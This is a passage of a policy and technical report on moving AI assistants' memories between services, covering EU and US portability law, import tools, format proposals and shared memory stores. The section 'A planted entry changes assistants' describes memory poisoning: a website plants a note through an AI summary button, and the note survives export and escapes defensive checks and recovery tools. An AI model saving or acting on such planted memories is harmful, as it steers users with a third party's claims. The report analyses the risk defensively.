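In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities agreed that "provided" data includes both what a person types and what a service observes, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. They excluded what the company concludes from that data, such as a credit score. The user in the example could therefore take the records of the allergy and the late-night visit, but not the inferred fear of failure.

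The right also applies only to data processed on the basis of consent or a contract, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in its commentary *Connecting Competition and Privacy* (2025). Where Google relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis instead, it could refuse a request under Article 20.

A user can still get the inferred entry through the right of access and paste "Afraid of failing at work" into a new assistant. The exclusion of inferences therefore matters less for plain text than for a music service's profile, which may be a set of numbers that no other service can read. But the user would have to find the useful sentences in the company's reply, copy them by hand, and repeat this whenever the old assistant saved something new.

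### The Digital Markets Act

Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is much stronger. It applies to gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission has designated under the act. They must offer free portability, with continuous and real-time access, to users and any third party that a user authorises.

Under the GDPR, a user who tells an assistant about a new allergy would need to request another copy of their data to take that entry elsewhere. If Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act applied to the assistant, a rival could receive the entry the same day. Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, imagines people using several assistants that all hold the same information, so they can choose between them on quality.

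Article 6(9) covers data that the user provided or generated through their activity. Wilson Sonsini's commentary adds that the article applies whatever the company's legal basis for processing the data, and that it covers data about other people if the user supplied it. The transfer would therefore include a note that the user's sister is pregnant, though the sister has had no say. It may also take personal data out of Europe.

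Draft EU guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together also seem to exclude inferred data. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the draft in October 2025 (European Commission and EDPB, 2025). According to Baker Botts' *EDPB and European Commission Issue Joint Guidelines*, another law firm's summary, it covers observed data and data on the user's device but not derived or inferred data. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, wanted the guidelines to make that exclusion clearer. It also objected that the draft's idea of "generated" data goes beyond the GDPR.

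These guidelines are not final. The consultation closed on 4 December 2025, according to the EDPB's *Joint Guidelines* (2025) page, and drew more than 100 contributions. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026) gave the last quarter of the year as the expected date for the final version. In May, a Commission spokesperson still expected it by the end of the year, Agence Europe reported in *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December.

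The bigger limit is that the DMA covers only designated services. There were 23 at the end of 2025, run by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). They include search engines, social networks and operating systems, but no AI assistant.

The right works for these services, though few people use it. Gatekeepers have built interfaces that let other companies' software collect a user's data. Alphabet's lets a user make one request to have new data sent every day, week or month, and Meta's lets a user schedule repeated transfers for up to three years. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published with its April review of the DMA, reports that "thousands" of people use such tools and around 40 outside companies are connected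 to them. Those numbers are small given that most of these services have at least 45 million users each in the EU.

One of the Commission's examples is Fabric, a service that turns a person's exported platform data into background information for other apps and AI agents. The DMA already helps people bring their search history to an AI assistant, but it gives them no right to move the assistant's own memory to another service.

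### Could the DMA cover AI assistants?

The Commission can designate virtual assistants under the DMA, which defines them as software that handles requests or questions and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are the obvious examples, but *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, argues that AI-powered services can fit existing categories like this one. An assistant that searches the user's email and books a table fits the definition well, but a chatbot that only answers from its own model does not.

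A company normally has to notify the Commission once its service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, if the company is also large enough financially. Bendinelli thought ChatGPT probably met the user thresholds in December 2025, with 800 million weekly users and a million business users worldwide.

The second of those figures may not help, because for virtual assistants the DMA counts developers who make their software available through the assistant, not firms that buy subscriptions for their staff. The user numbers must also have held for three financial years, which is harder for a young service. By April 2026, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

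In its April review, the Commission prioritized assessing whether new measures are needed for AI. This includes monitoring whether to designate certain AI services as virtual assistants and whether to investigate adding AI as a separate category. Some respondents to its consultation wanted the data-sharing duties to cover chatbot histories. Gatekeepers and groups affiliated with them replied that AI companies already compete strongly and that the technology is too new to regulate this way.

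*AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported in June that large technology companies were giving EU enforcers figures on how many people use their assistants. No AI assistant is known to have been designated a gatekeeper since then.

The Commission did designate two cloud services in December, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* that neither met the usual size thresholds. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said more investigations were coming, with AI and cloud at the top of the list. The designations cover cloud computing, not assistants such as Copilot, but they show that the Commission is willing to designate a service because of its importance even if it doesn't meet the size thresholds.

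The Commission opened the two cloud investigations in November 2025, and the companies now have six months to comply. At the same pace, if an investigation into an AI assistant began in January 2027, users could not exercise the right until mid-2028. A company that met the thresholds could face the duty sooner, because the Commission normally has 45 working days to decide after a company notifies it.

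The DMA also lets the Commission apply only some of the duties, which can include Article 6(9), to a company that doesn't yet have a lasting position but probably soon will. This would suit AI assistants quite well, since it would protect people's ability to leave before most of them had built up years of memories.

Two other routes are possible, but both could cover only part of an assistant. The European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, which contains no portability right. The DMA also has a search engine category. If the Commission applied it to ChatGPT, Article 6(9) would cover data from the use of the search service, and OpenAI could argue that this excludes memories from ordinary chats.

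The DMA could also cover AI through services that are already designated. Hausfeld argues that the act applies when a gatekeeper builds AI into one of these services, and the Commission holds Alphabet responsible for making the AI Overviews in Google Search comply with it. On that reading, users could export their conversations with AI in Google Search but might have no right to export the same conversations from the separate Gemini app.

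### Why the Data Act helps little

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. Its portability rules mainly concern connected devices, such as cars and smart ovens, and cloud services.

The act covers virtual assistants only when they interact with a connected device. It applies to the data from a command to heat the oven to 180 degrees, but not to a peanut allergy the user mentions to the same assistant while planning dinner. It also excludes information that a company infers from device data, so it wouldn't cover the fear of failure even if that had been inferred from a connected device.

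The cloud rules help customers switch providers. A company that rents online storage for its agents' memory could use them to move the whole store. The rules suit a business moving its files between similar suppliers much better than a person moving a few hundred notes about themselves. A consumer could still try to argue that ChatGPT is a cloud service, since the definition includes some software that runs online. According to the Data Transfer Initiative, the Digital Omnibus package may exempt some smaller providers from parts of these rules.

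### The American laws in force

Congress has passed no general portability law. In 2021, the House Judiciary Committee approved the ACCESS Act, a portability bill for the largest online platforms, but it never became law. Portability in the US therefore depends mostly on state law.

California's existing privacy law gives residents a limited version of the right. A business has 45 days to provide the specific information it obtained from the consumer and, where technically feasible, must use a format that the consumer can pass to another company. This should cover the allergy the user typed. The fear the assistant inferred comes under the separate right to know, which doesn't clearly require a portable format.

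Utah's Digital Choice Act took effect in July 2026, and South Dakota's is due to take effect in July 2027. Both require social media platforms to support direct transfers of users' data, including their social graph (the record of their connections and interactions), to other services. The acts don't bind a company that only runs an AI assistant. It is less clear whether they cover chats with a chatbot inside a social network, because a user could argue that those chats are part of their data on the platform.

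According to the Data Transfer Initiative, New York, Minnesota and South Carolina have considered similar acts. It describes only the California and Virginia versions as covering AI.

### California's AB 2169

AB 2169 would have gone further on assistant memory than any law in force. *AB 2169* (2026), an entry in the news organisation CalMatters' database of state legislation, includes the bill's text before and after its amendment in April.

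The bill defined contextual data as what a user gives an AI model and the data that results from using it, including prompts, conversation histories, files, preferences, metadata and anything the model generates or infers from the user's interactions with it. All three sample entries would have qualified. The company would have had five business days after a request to supply a copy, in a portable form as far as technically feasible.

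The bill also required a live interface between AI models. A user could have told ChatGPT to share their contextual data with Claude, and ChatGPT's interface would have notified Claude whenever there was new data. Companies would have had to use an open protocol, a public technical standard without licence fees or patent restrictions, and offer every rival reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They would have needed the user's consent to transfer any data.

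The April amendment weakened this by requiring the interface only where technically feasible. It also changed who had to comply, from anyone who deploys an AI model to anyone who makes a model available to others. Both versions exempted businesses that only use another company's model, for example through its API.

This exemption works poorly when the company that stores a user's memories isn't the one that provides the model. Suppose a small company builds a recipe assistant on OpenAI's model and keeps users' memories in its own database. If a user asked for a copy, the bill would have required the recipe company to forward the request to OpenAI. OpenAI would have had to answer it, but might never have stored the memories. The user might have had to fall back on California's existing privacy law, which covers only businesses that are above a certain size or sell data in certain ways.

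Social media companies, unlike AI companies, could withhold inferences about a user that they had generated internally. A company with both kinds of product, such as Meta, could have argued that a note its assistant made inside Instagram fell under the social media rules. The duty to delete data on request applied only to social media companies, although CalMatters' AI-generated summary extends it to AI companies.

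The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 8–2 on 21 April 2026. On 13 May the Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills' cost to the state, put it on the "suspense file", where costly bills wait for a joint decision. The committee held the bill there the next day. It usually gives no reasons for such decisions, so the vote doesn't show whether the problem was the cost or opposition from business.

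The bill's record shows no further action after that. The two-year session ended on 30 November, so supporters would have to start again with a new bill. The Data Transfer Initiative had thought California's act might become the most influential of the state laws, because companies often apply Californian rules nationwide.

### Virginia's SB 85

Virginia's bill got further, passing the state Senate 40–0 on 10 February 2026, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB85* (2026). The House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee tabled it 18–3 on 9 March, and the session ended five days later. BillTrack50's *VA SB85* (2026) records the committee's vote but no reason for it.

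The version that passed, the Virginia Senate's *Senate Bill No. 85* (2026), was more modest than California's. Its definition of contextual data covered information that a user provides over multiple sessions and the context around it, such as prompts, histories, files, preferences and metadata. That includes the allergy and probably the time of the late-night visit. The definition didn't mention inferences. A user could have argued that "Afraid of failing at work" was context associated with their chats, but the company could reasonably have replied that the part of the bill about copies covered only data the consumer had "previously provided".

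An operator would have had 45 days to supply a copy, with a possible 45-day extension. Like California's bill, Virginia's required a live interface that used an open protocol, but companies could limit the number of requests and charge a reasonable fee for access. The bill exempted developers who give an AI system away and do not control the service through which people use it. It would have taken effect in July 2027.

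A later version seems to have let companies withhold internal inferences, according to BillTrack50's automatic summary, which appears to describe a House draft. The summary also says that companies couldn't have treated imported data differently from their own. This rule was perhaps meant to protect people's privacy after a transfer, but read literally, it could have stopped an assistant from marking imported memories as less trustworthy until the user had checked them.

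### Should inferences move too?

Of the laws and bills that could apply to an assistant, only California's clearly included inferences. Companies object that they paid for the systems that produce them, and that handing over inferences could reveal how those systems work. AB 2169 excluded trade secrets from contextual data to meet this objection. But that would have let a company withhold an inference by calling it a trade secret, and the user would have had to rely on the state's attorney general to challenge the company.

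An inference such as "Afraid of failing at work" is unlikely to reveal a trade secret, because it describes the user and reveals almost nothing about the method used to infer it. It also isn't much of a secret if the company already displays it on a memory page. Embeddings and relevance scores reveal more about the system, and they are of little use to an assistant that relies on a different one. A law could therefore require companies to hand over the text of an inference but let them keep the embeddings and scores.

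Companies have a better point about large numbers of transfers. A rival that received a million profiles could learn what another company's system records and how it words its notes, and might train its own system to do the same. A ban on using transferred memories for anything except serving the user they came from would address this. AB 2169 had a rule against exploiting data in transit, but it covered only transfers between social media platforms.

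Users also have reasons to be wary of transferring an assistant's inferences about them. An inference may be wrong, or accurate but embarrassing, and some people may want a fresh start with a new assistant. This is a reason to let them choose which entries to transfer. AB 2169 expressly let people share selected parts of their social graph, but for contextual data it mentioned only a choice of which AI models would receive it.

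A broad right to transfer memories would also cover planted ones. The false entry that the user has outgrown a peanut allergy came from a stranger's web page, so the user neither typed it nor revealed it through their behaviour. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, a company that knew the entry's source could reasonably leave it out. AB 2169 covered any "derivative data" associated with the user's interactions, which probably includes the entry. Neither text required companies to check whether a memory was true before sending it, and such a duty would be unrealistic. A duty to include any record of an entry's source would be easier to meet. AB 2169 came close by listing metadata, but it didn't say the metadata had to include the source.

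### Lock-in, security and cost

Supporters of portability worry mainly about lock-in. Bendinelli argues that an assistant gets more useful as it learns about a person, so a new one seems worse than it is. The technical obstacles are small, because prompts and memories are mostly plain text and most chatbots already export a file. Many assistants also use the same open standard to connect to services such as email, so those connections could move too, perhaps with their permissions.

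Bendinelli also wrote in December 2025 that no chatbot let people import such data, but some companies now voluntarily offer import tools. Opponents can reasonably cite this as a sign that competition is working. But a company has much more reason to help people arrive than leave, and it can withdraw a voluntary tool at any time. Bendinelli gives no figures on how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

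CalMatters lists the Anxious Generation Foundation among the supporters of AB 2169, and the California Chamber of Commerce and CalBroadband, a broadband industry group, among its opponents. It does not give their arguments.

Transferring memory carries security risks, particularly through live interfaces. Unlike a one-time download, a live connection keeps sending whatever the user tells their assistant next. If someone approves an untrustworthy app and forgets about it, the app could receive notes about their health and marriage for months. AB 2169 called for recipients to take reasonable security and privacy measures, but it didn't require anyone to vet the recipients first. The Data Transfer Initiative promotes a registry of trusted services to help with vetting, and the EU's draft guidelines discuss how gatekeepers should approve third parties.

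Gatekeepers can also use security as an excuse. Bitkom warns that the EU's draft could create unintended security and privacy risks, while the Commission hopes the final guidelines will stop gatekeepers from using "fallacious privacy and security arguments" to avoid their duties. Both concerns can be valid. A sensible compromise would let a company refuse a recipient that fails a published security test, but would not let it write a different test for each rival.

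Cost is a stronger objection to the American bills than to the DMA. Article 6(9) applies to some of the world's richest companies, which can afford to run an interface for free. A breach can cost them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. AB 2169 had no minimum size for AI companies, so a start-up with its own model and 5,000 users would have needed a live interface, up-to-date documentation and a five-day process for requests, unless it could show that the interface wasn't technically feasible.

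The fines would have been up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional. If each late copy counted as one violation, a company that missed the deadline for 10,000 users could have owed $25 million. OpenAI could survive that, but the small competitors that portability is meant to help probably couldn't. A new bill could avoid this by requiring every company to provide a copy and only the largest to run a live interface.

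## Moving a memory between assistants

A European user can ask one company to send their data directly to another, but such transfers remain rare for AI assistants, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). People who switch assistants mostly copy and paste.

### Copy, paste and upload

Anthropic was offering a tool for moving memories between assistants by early March 2026, and Google released one on 26 March. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells users to copy a ready-made prompt from Claude's settings and give it to their old assistant. The prompt requests every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past chats, in the user's own words where possible and with dates if there are any. The user pastes the reply into a box in Claude and clicks "Add to memory". Claude then extracts the key information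 and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review. According to Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over*, this takes under a minute, but the company still calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not incorporate some memories.

Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, as it stood in April 2026, describes the same method and a second one, in which a user downloads their whole chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads the archive to Gemini. This can take up to a day, and the user can then continue the old conversations in Gemini. The import tools didn't work on employer or school accounts, or in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where people have some of the strongest legal rights to move their data.

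Moving memories out of ChatGPT and Copilot is easier to describe than moving them in. ChatGPT users can download their chats from the "Data controls" page, and Claude accepts memories from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, according to Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) in *Memory Belongs to the User*. Someone moving to ChatGPT can paste in their old assistant's list of memories and ask ChatGPT to remember it, without a special tool. Meta accepts chat files from other services, according to Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*.

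### What goes missing

When a user pastes a memory into Claude from another assistant, the old assistant has first written out what it stored, and Claude then selects what to keep. Either model may drop an entry or change its meaning. Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work and warns that Claude may not retain imported personal details. A user who moves to Claude could therefore lose the record of a peanut allergy even if the old assistant exported it correctly.

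The old assistant may not export the memory perfectly either. The closest evidence comes from tests by Jarin and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and Copilot gave only about half as many details when asked a general question as when asked about each detail. Anthropic's prompt would probably do better than a general question because it lists categories such as projects, tools and family. It also asks the assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but this is a weak check because a model that missed an entry once can easily miss it again.

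Users can check the exported text against the memory page in the old assistant's settings. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* also tells readers to make sure ChatGPT's memory is on before they start.

Dates survive only if the old assistant has them and includes them. The format that Anthropic requests has a place for each memory's date and content but not its source. "Afraid of failing at work" may appear beside "Lives in Leeds" with nothing to show that the assistant inferred the first and the user stated the second. Gaertner (2026) makes a similar point in *A Durable Synthesis of You* about Google's launch demonstration, in which the pasted text is presented as "a durable synthesis" of somebody's memories, although the user wrote none of it.

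Agents lose more than chatbots do when only their memories are moved. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software around it. The harness holds memories, files, tools and the rules that limit what the agent may do. Suppose a company's old agent had a supplier's bank account number and a rule that it must ask before paying anyone. If only the memories move, the new agent has the account number but may not have the rule.

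A memory may also suit the model that wrote it better than a model that receives it. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with 48 invented histories and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so the models couldn't guess them. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote notes on the histories, then answered the questions using their own notes and the other model's.

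Swapping the notes raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 13.3 in the other. Accuracy can improve because a model may receive better notes than it would have written. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, and Llama's kept 64.5%. Averaged over both directions, the loss didn't exceed the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray had set in advance.

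When the models had to record facts in a fixed form instead, such as "project A – deadline – Friday", swapping made almost no difference. That form works well for deadlines, but it can hold only the kinds of fact its designers planned for. It would be awkward for recording that someone likes blunt criticism of their essays but not of their cooking.

Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the notes' shortfall in accuracy to information that the first model left out when writing them, before any transfer. When the new model had only these notes to work from, it could not repair them well enough in any of the 48 cases to reach 90% of what it achieved with its own notes. With the original history, it reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of transfer.

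The tests used small models and scripted histories, so the percentages are a poor guide to how ChatGPT or Claude would perform. But the repairs failed because a model can't recover a fact from notes that omit it, and that is true of any assistant. Anyone about to close an account should therefore download the chat archive first, even if they only plan to paste a summary.

When a business moves a whole searchable store to a system with a different embedding model, the new system has to recompute every embedding, because embeddings from different models don't match even if they are the same length. Goyal and Ray gained 11.9 points of accuracy by upgrading every embedding but only 5 by upgrading half, and the half-finished upgrade produced no error message. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) calls for benchmarks that test whether memory can move between agents with its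 behaviour and safeguards intact.

### A planted entry changes assistants

Suppose a user clicks an AI summary button on an accounting firm's website in March. Their assistant, A, saves a note that the user trusts this firm for tax advice. In September the user switches to assistant B.

The user gives A the export prompt, and A lists the note with everything else, as a date in March followed by "Trusts this firm for tax advice". The date makes the entry look more reliable, and nothing in the entry refers to the button. If the firm had planted an instruction, such as one to always cite its website, A would probably list it among the user's own instructions, since Anthropic's prompt has a category for those.

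Next, the user pastes the list into B and asks B to save it. When A first read the planted text, a careful model could have noticed that it was odd for a summary request to also ask for a lasting note. B has no such clue, because it receives only a list of facts from its own user. One of the defensive prompts in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues allows a save only if the user requests it in their own typed words, separately from any uploaded document. A pasted import would pass that test because the user did ask B to save it.

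B now stores the note as the user's own statement. When the user asks in January who should do their tax return, B recommends the firm.

This sequence is an inference from the design of the tools, so no success rate can be given. The losses described above could remove a planted entry as easily as a true one. Claude might drop a false note about a peanut allergy because it is unrelated to work, but its memory is meant to keep notes like a false one about an accountant.

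Removing the planted note would be harder after the move. The recovery tool in *memorywire* first removes entries that came from untrusted sources, then sets aside trusted ones that read like orders. In B, the note lists the user as its source and contains no order, so both steps would probably miss it. If the user has closed their account with A, the conversation that could explain the note may be gone too.

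Uploading a chat archive preserves more of that evidence, since the archive includes the conversation in which A saved the note. But the archive may also include the hostile text, which B would then read. Google says that uploading an archive again adds any new conversations and overwrites those imported before, so a second upload may well restore an imported chat that the user has deleted from Gemini but not from the archive.

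With import tools, users also get used to pasting long blocks of text into an assistant's memory, a habit an attacker could exploit. The Data Transfer Initiative notes that strangers on the internet are already guiding people through switching assistants. A malicious guide could offer an "improved" export prompt that tells the old assistant to include a few extra facts.

### Formats that would carry more

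A safer export would tell B where each entry came from and whether anybody had approved it.

| What to record | For the accounting note | How B could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A pre-filled link on the firm's website | Treat the note as the firm's claim, not the user's |
| Date | Saved in March, never confirmed since | Ask about old entries before relying on them |
| Approval | None | Put the note at the top of the list for review |
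| Type | A claim about the user's preferences | Apply stricter rules if it were an instruction |

B should then show the user the entries before saving them. Claude's import lets users review entries only after they are in memory, although users can edit the text before pasting it. Reviewing a long list is tedious. Dash and colleagues found in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* that ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked, so many entries may also be unfamiliar. An import screen could make reviewing easier by first showing the entries the user never approved, then letting the user accept the rest as a group.

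B can't be sure that A's labels are right. If A recorded the pre-filled link as a message from the user, the export would repeat the mistake. A digital signature wouldn't help, because it shows only who produced the file and that nobody has changed it since.

At least five overlapping proposals for a common format had appeared by July 2026, including *memorywire*. *Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026) proposed another in February and compared it to the standard files people use to move contacts and calendars. Ravindran proposed a third, also abbreviated PAM, for verified transfers between agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts a draft of a fourth.

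Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues at the software company MacPaw describe the fifth in the most detail. In their format, Portable Memory, an export is a folder of text files that the user can read. It contains the memories, a log of changes and a list of deletions. The list also identifies anything the old system derived from each deleted memory, such as facts and embeddings. The new assistant has to apply the deletions before it adds anything, so an outdated copy can't bring back something the user erased.

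The new assistant must also keep any field it doesn't recognize. If assistant A added a label for pre-filled links, assistant B would keep the label and include it in a later move to assistant C, even if B ignored it. The format leaves out embeddings, which each assistant recomputes from the text.

So far, MacPaw has written both working versions of the software, and one memory system, also MacPaw's, uses the format. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues say adoption is unproven. ChatGPT and Claude users could convert their files with MacPaw's adapters, but the adapters can't add a source that the original export didn't record.

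A common format would be most useful for information about each memory, such as who wrote it. The content largely doesn't need one, because a language model can read almost any list, which is why copy and paste works. But a model can't tell from the sentence "Trusts this firm for tax advice" whether the firm wrote it. Companies could agree on four or five fields for this kind of information long before they agree on everything else.

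The Data Transfer Initiative has already developed a shared format for whole conversations with the AI company Inflection. The Initiative considers chat histories manageable because it is clear where companies keep them, while an agent's personal data is richer and harder to locate. In *Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable* (June 2026), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, argued that companies could already do more, especially about imports.

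CDT has since built Selective Memory, a free tool that people can run between an export and an import. It reads a ChatGPT or Claude archive on the user's own computer and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations about subjects such as health, money and location. The user chooses what to keep or black out and gets a cleaned file for the new assistant. CDT calls the tool a demonstration meant to prompt companies to act. Using it currently takes patience, because people have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. The tool searches for sensitive information, not false information, so it might flag the planted allergy note but would probably miss the accounting one.

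### Other people's details and false requests

A user's memories include information about other people. Anthropic's prompt specifically requests details about family, and Sanglaji's *Make the switch*, Google's launch announcement, describes relationships as one of the things Gemini can learn from an import. If the user has mentioned a sister's pregnancy, that information is transferred too. In April, Google's terms allowed it to use imported chats to train its AI models.

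Asking the sister for permission would be impractical for most users, and a ban on moving anything about other people would remove much of what makes a memory useful. A reasonable default would be to leave out other people's health, legal and money problems unless the user selects them. Software would have to judge which entries to leave out, and it would sometimes get this wrong. For example, "Prefers flights with a short walk to the gate because his mother uses a stick" contains both a travel preference and a medical detail.

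Moving memories between personal and work accounts creates a similar problem. Claude's import tool is available on Team and Enterprise plans, where administrators can export data that includes members' memories. An employee who imports personal history to get better help at work may be giving the employer access to it.

An export also gathers scattered information into something easy to steal. Anyone who picks up an unlocked phone could paste in the export prompt and get the owner's job, family and worries in a single reply. Downloading Claude's chat archive is a little harder, because Anthropic sends the link to the account's email address, but an agent with access to both the account and the inbox could still do it. Tech and Social Cohesion, a newsletter with a peacebuilding perspective, warns that a chat archive on a phone could endanger its owner at a checkpoint. It adds that in Goma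 or Aleppo, details such as religion or ethnicity carry very different risks from those CDT's tool looks for.

In a direct transfer, the company holding the memory has to decide whether the request really comes from the user. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* warns that false requests will become a bigger risk as agents ask for data on people's behalf. It recommends that both companies check each other's security, privacy and authentication methods. The Initiative's Data Trust Registry vets services that want to receive data, including whether their consent screens match what they do with it.

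Vetting the recipient protects against dishonest companies but not against a forged request to transfer a memory to an honest one. To guard against forged requests, the old company could require a fresh login and notify the account holder before it releases anything. A day's wait would barely inconvenience someone switching assistants. Borem and Dusseault (2026), in *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, name a lack of trust between services as one of the main barriers to moving data, along with poor usability and incompatible systems.

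### One store for several assistants

Users could keep their memory store on their own computer or with an independent service, and let several assistants use it. They then wouldn't need to move their memories between assistants.

Fabric has released a program that prepares a ChatGPT archive or Instagram stories for agents such as OpenClaw on the user's own machine, so the agent doesn't need access to the original accounts. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has a project on a personal memory that people could share selectively, depending on who is asking and why. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose compelling AI companies to open their memories to rival applications through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to tools and data.

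| | The assistant's provider | The user's own device | An independent service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the whole store | The provider; the user sees what the settings show | The user, and anyone who gets into the device | The service, and the user if it allows this |
| Who secures it | The provider | The user | The service |
| What one planted entry reaches | One assistant, until the user exports it | Every assistant that reads the store | Every assistant that reads the store |
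| Who can search many users' stores for a known attack | The provider | Nobody | The service |

A shared store is riskier if every assistant can write to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has three assistants and that each has a 10% chance of saving a certain planted entry. With three separate stores, an average of 0.3 assistants end up with it. With one shared store, the chance that at least one assistant saves the entry is

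1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

and all three then read it, so an average of 0.81 assistants have it. If only one assistant may write to the store, the average falls back to 0.3, although all three are then affected together. (This assumes the three chances are independent.) The weakest assistant matters most when all can write, because a cautious one will read whatever a careless one has saved.

The average also doesn't account for differences in what each assistant can do. A planted account number is fairly harmless in a chatbot that helps with recipes, but in a shared store it can reach the agent that pays the bills. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues list access limits, which would let an agent see only the part of the memory it needs, as an open question for their format.

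A shared store is easier to clean up after an attack, since the user has to delete the planted entry only once. If someone regularly pastes memories between three separate assistants, a planted entry can spread to all three stores, and they have to find and delete it in each.

Users who keep the memory store on their own computer still share some of its contents with the provider. The assistant needs the relevant entries to answer a question, so the user's software sends them with the question, and they may remain in the chat record. The provider sees a few entries at a time instead of the whole store. That would be a worthwhile improvement for many people, but few of them can protect a laptop as well as a large company protects its servers.

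An independent service could take on that work if people had some way to judge it. The Data Transfer Initiative reports that the British government is consulting on a voluntary scheme to authorise data intermediaries, with a possible public register or trust mark. Banking offers a precedent for limiting what such services can do. Moure and colleagues contrast the US standard for sharing bank data, which lets other companies read it, with European rules that made banks give other companies access to services that act on an account. Access to an assistant's memory could be divided the same way, with reading allowed by default and writing allowed only for an assistant the user has chosen to trust with it.
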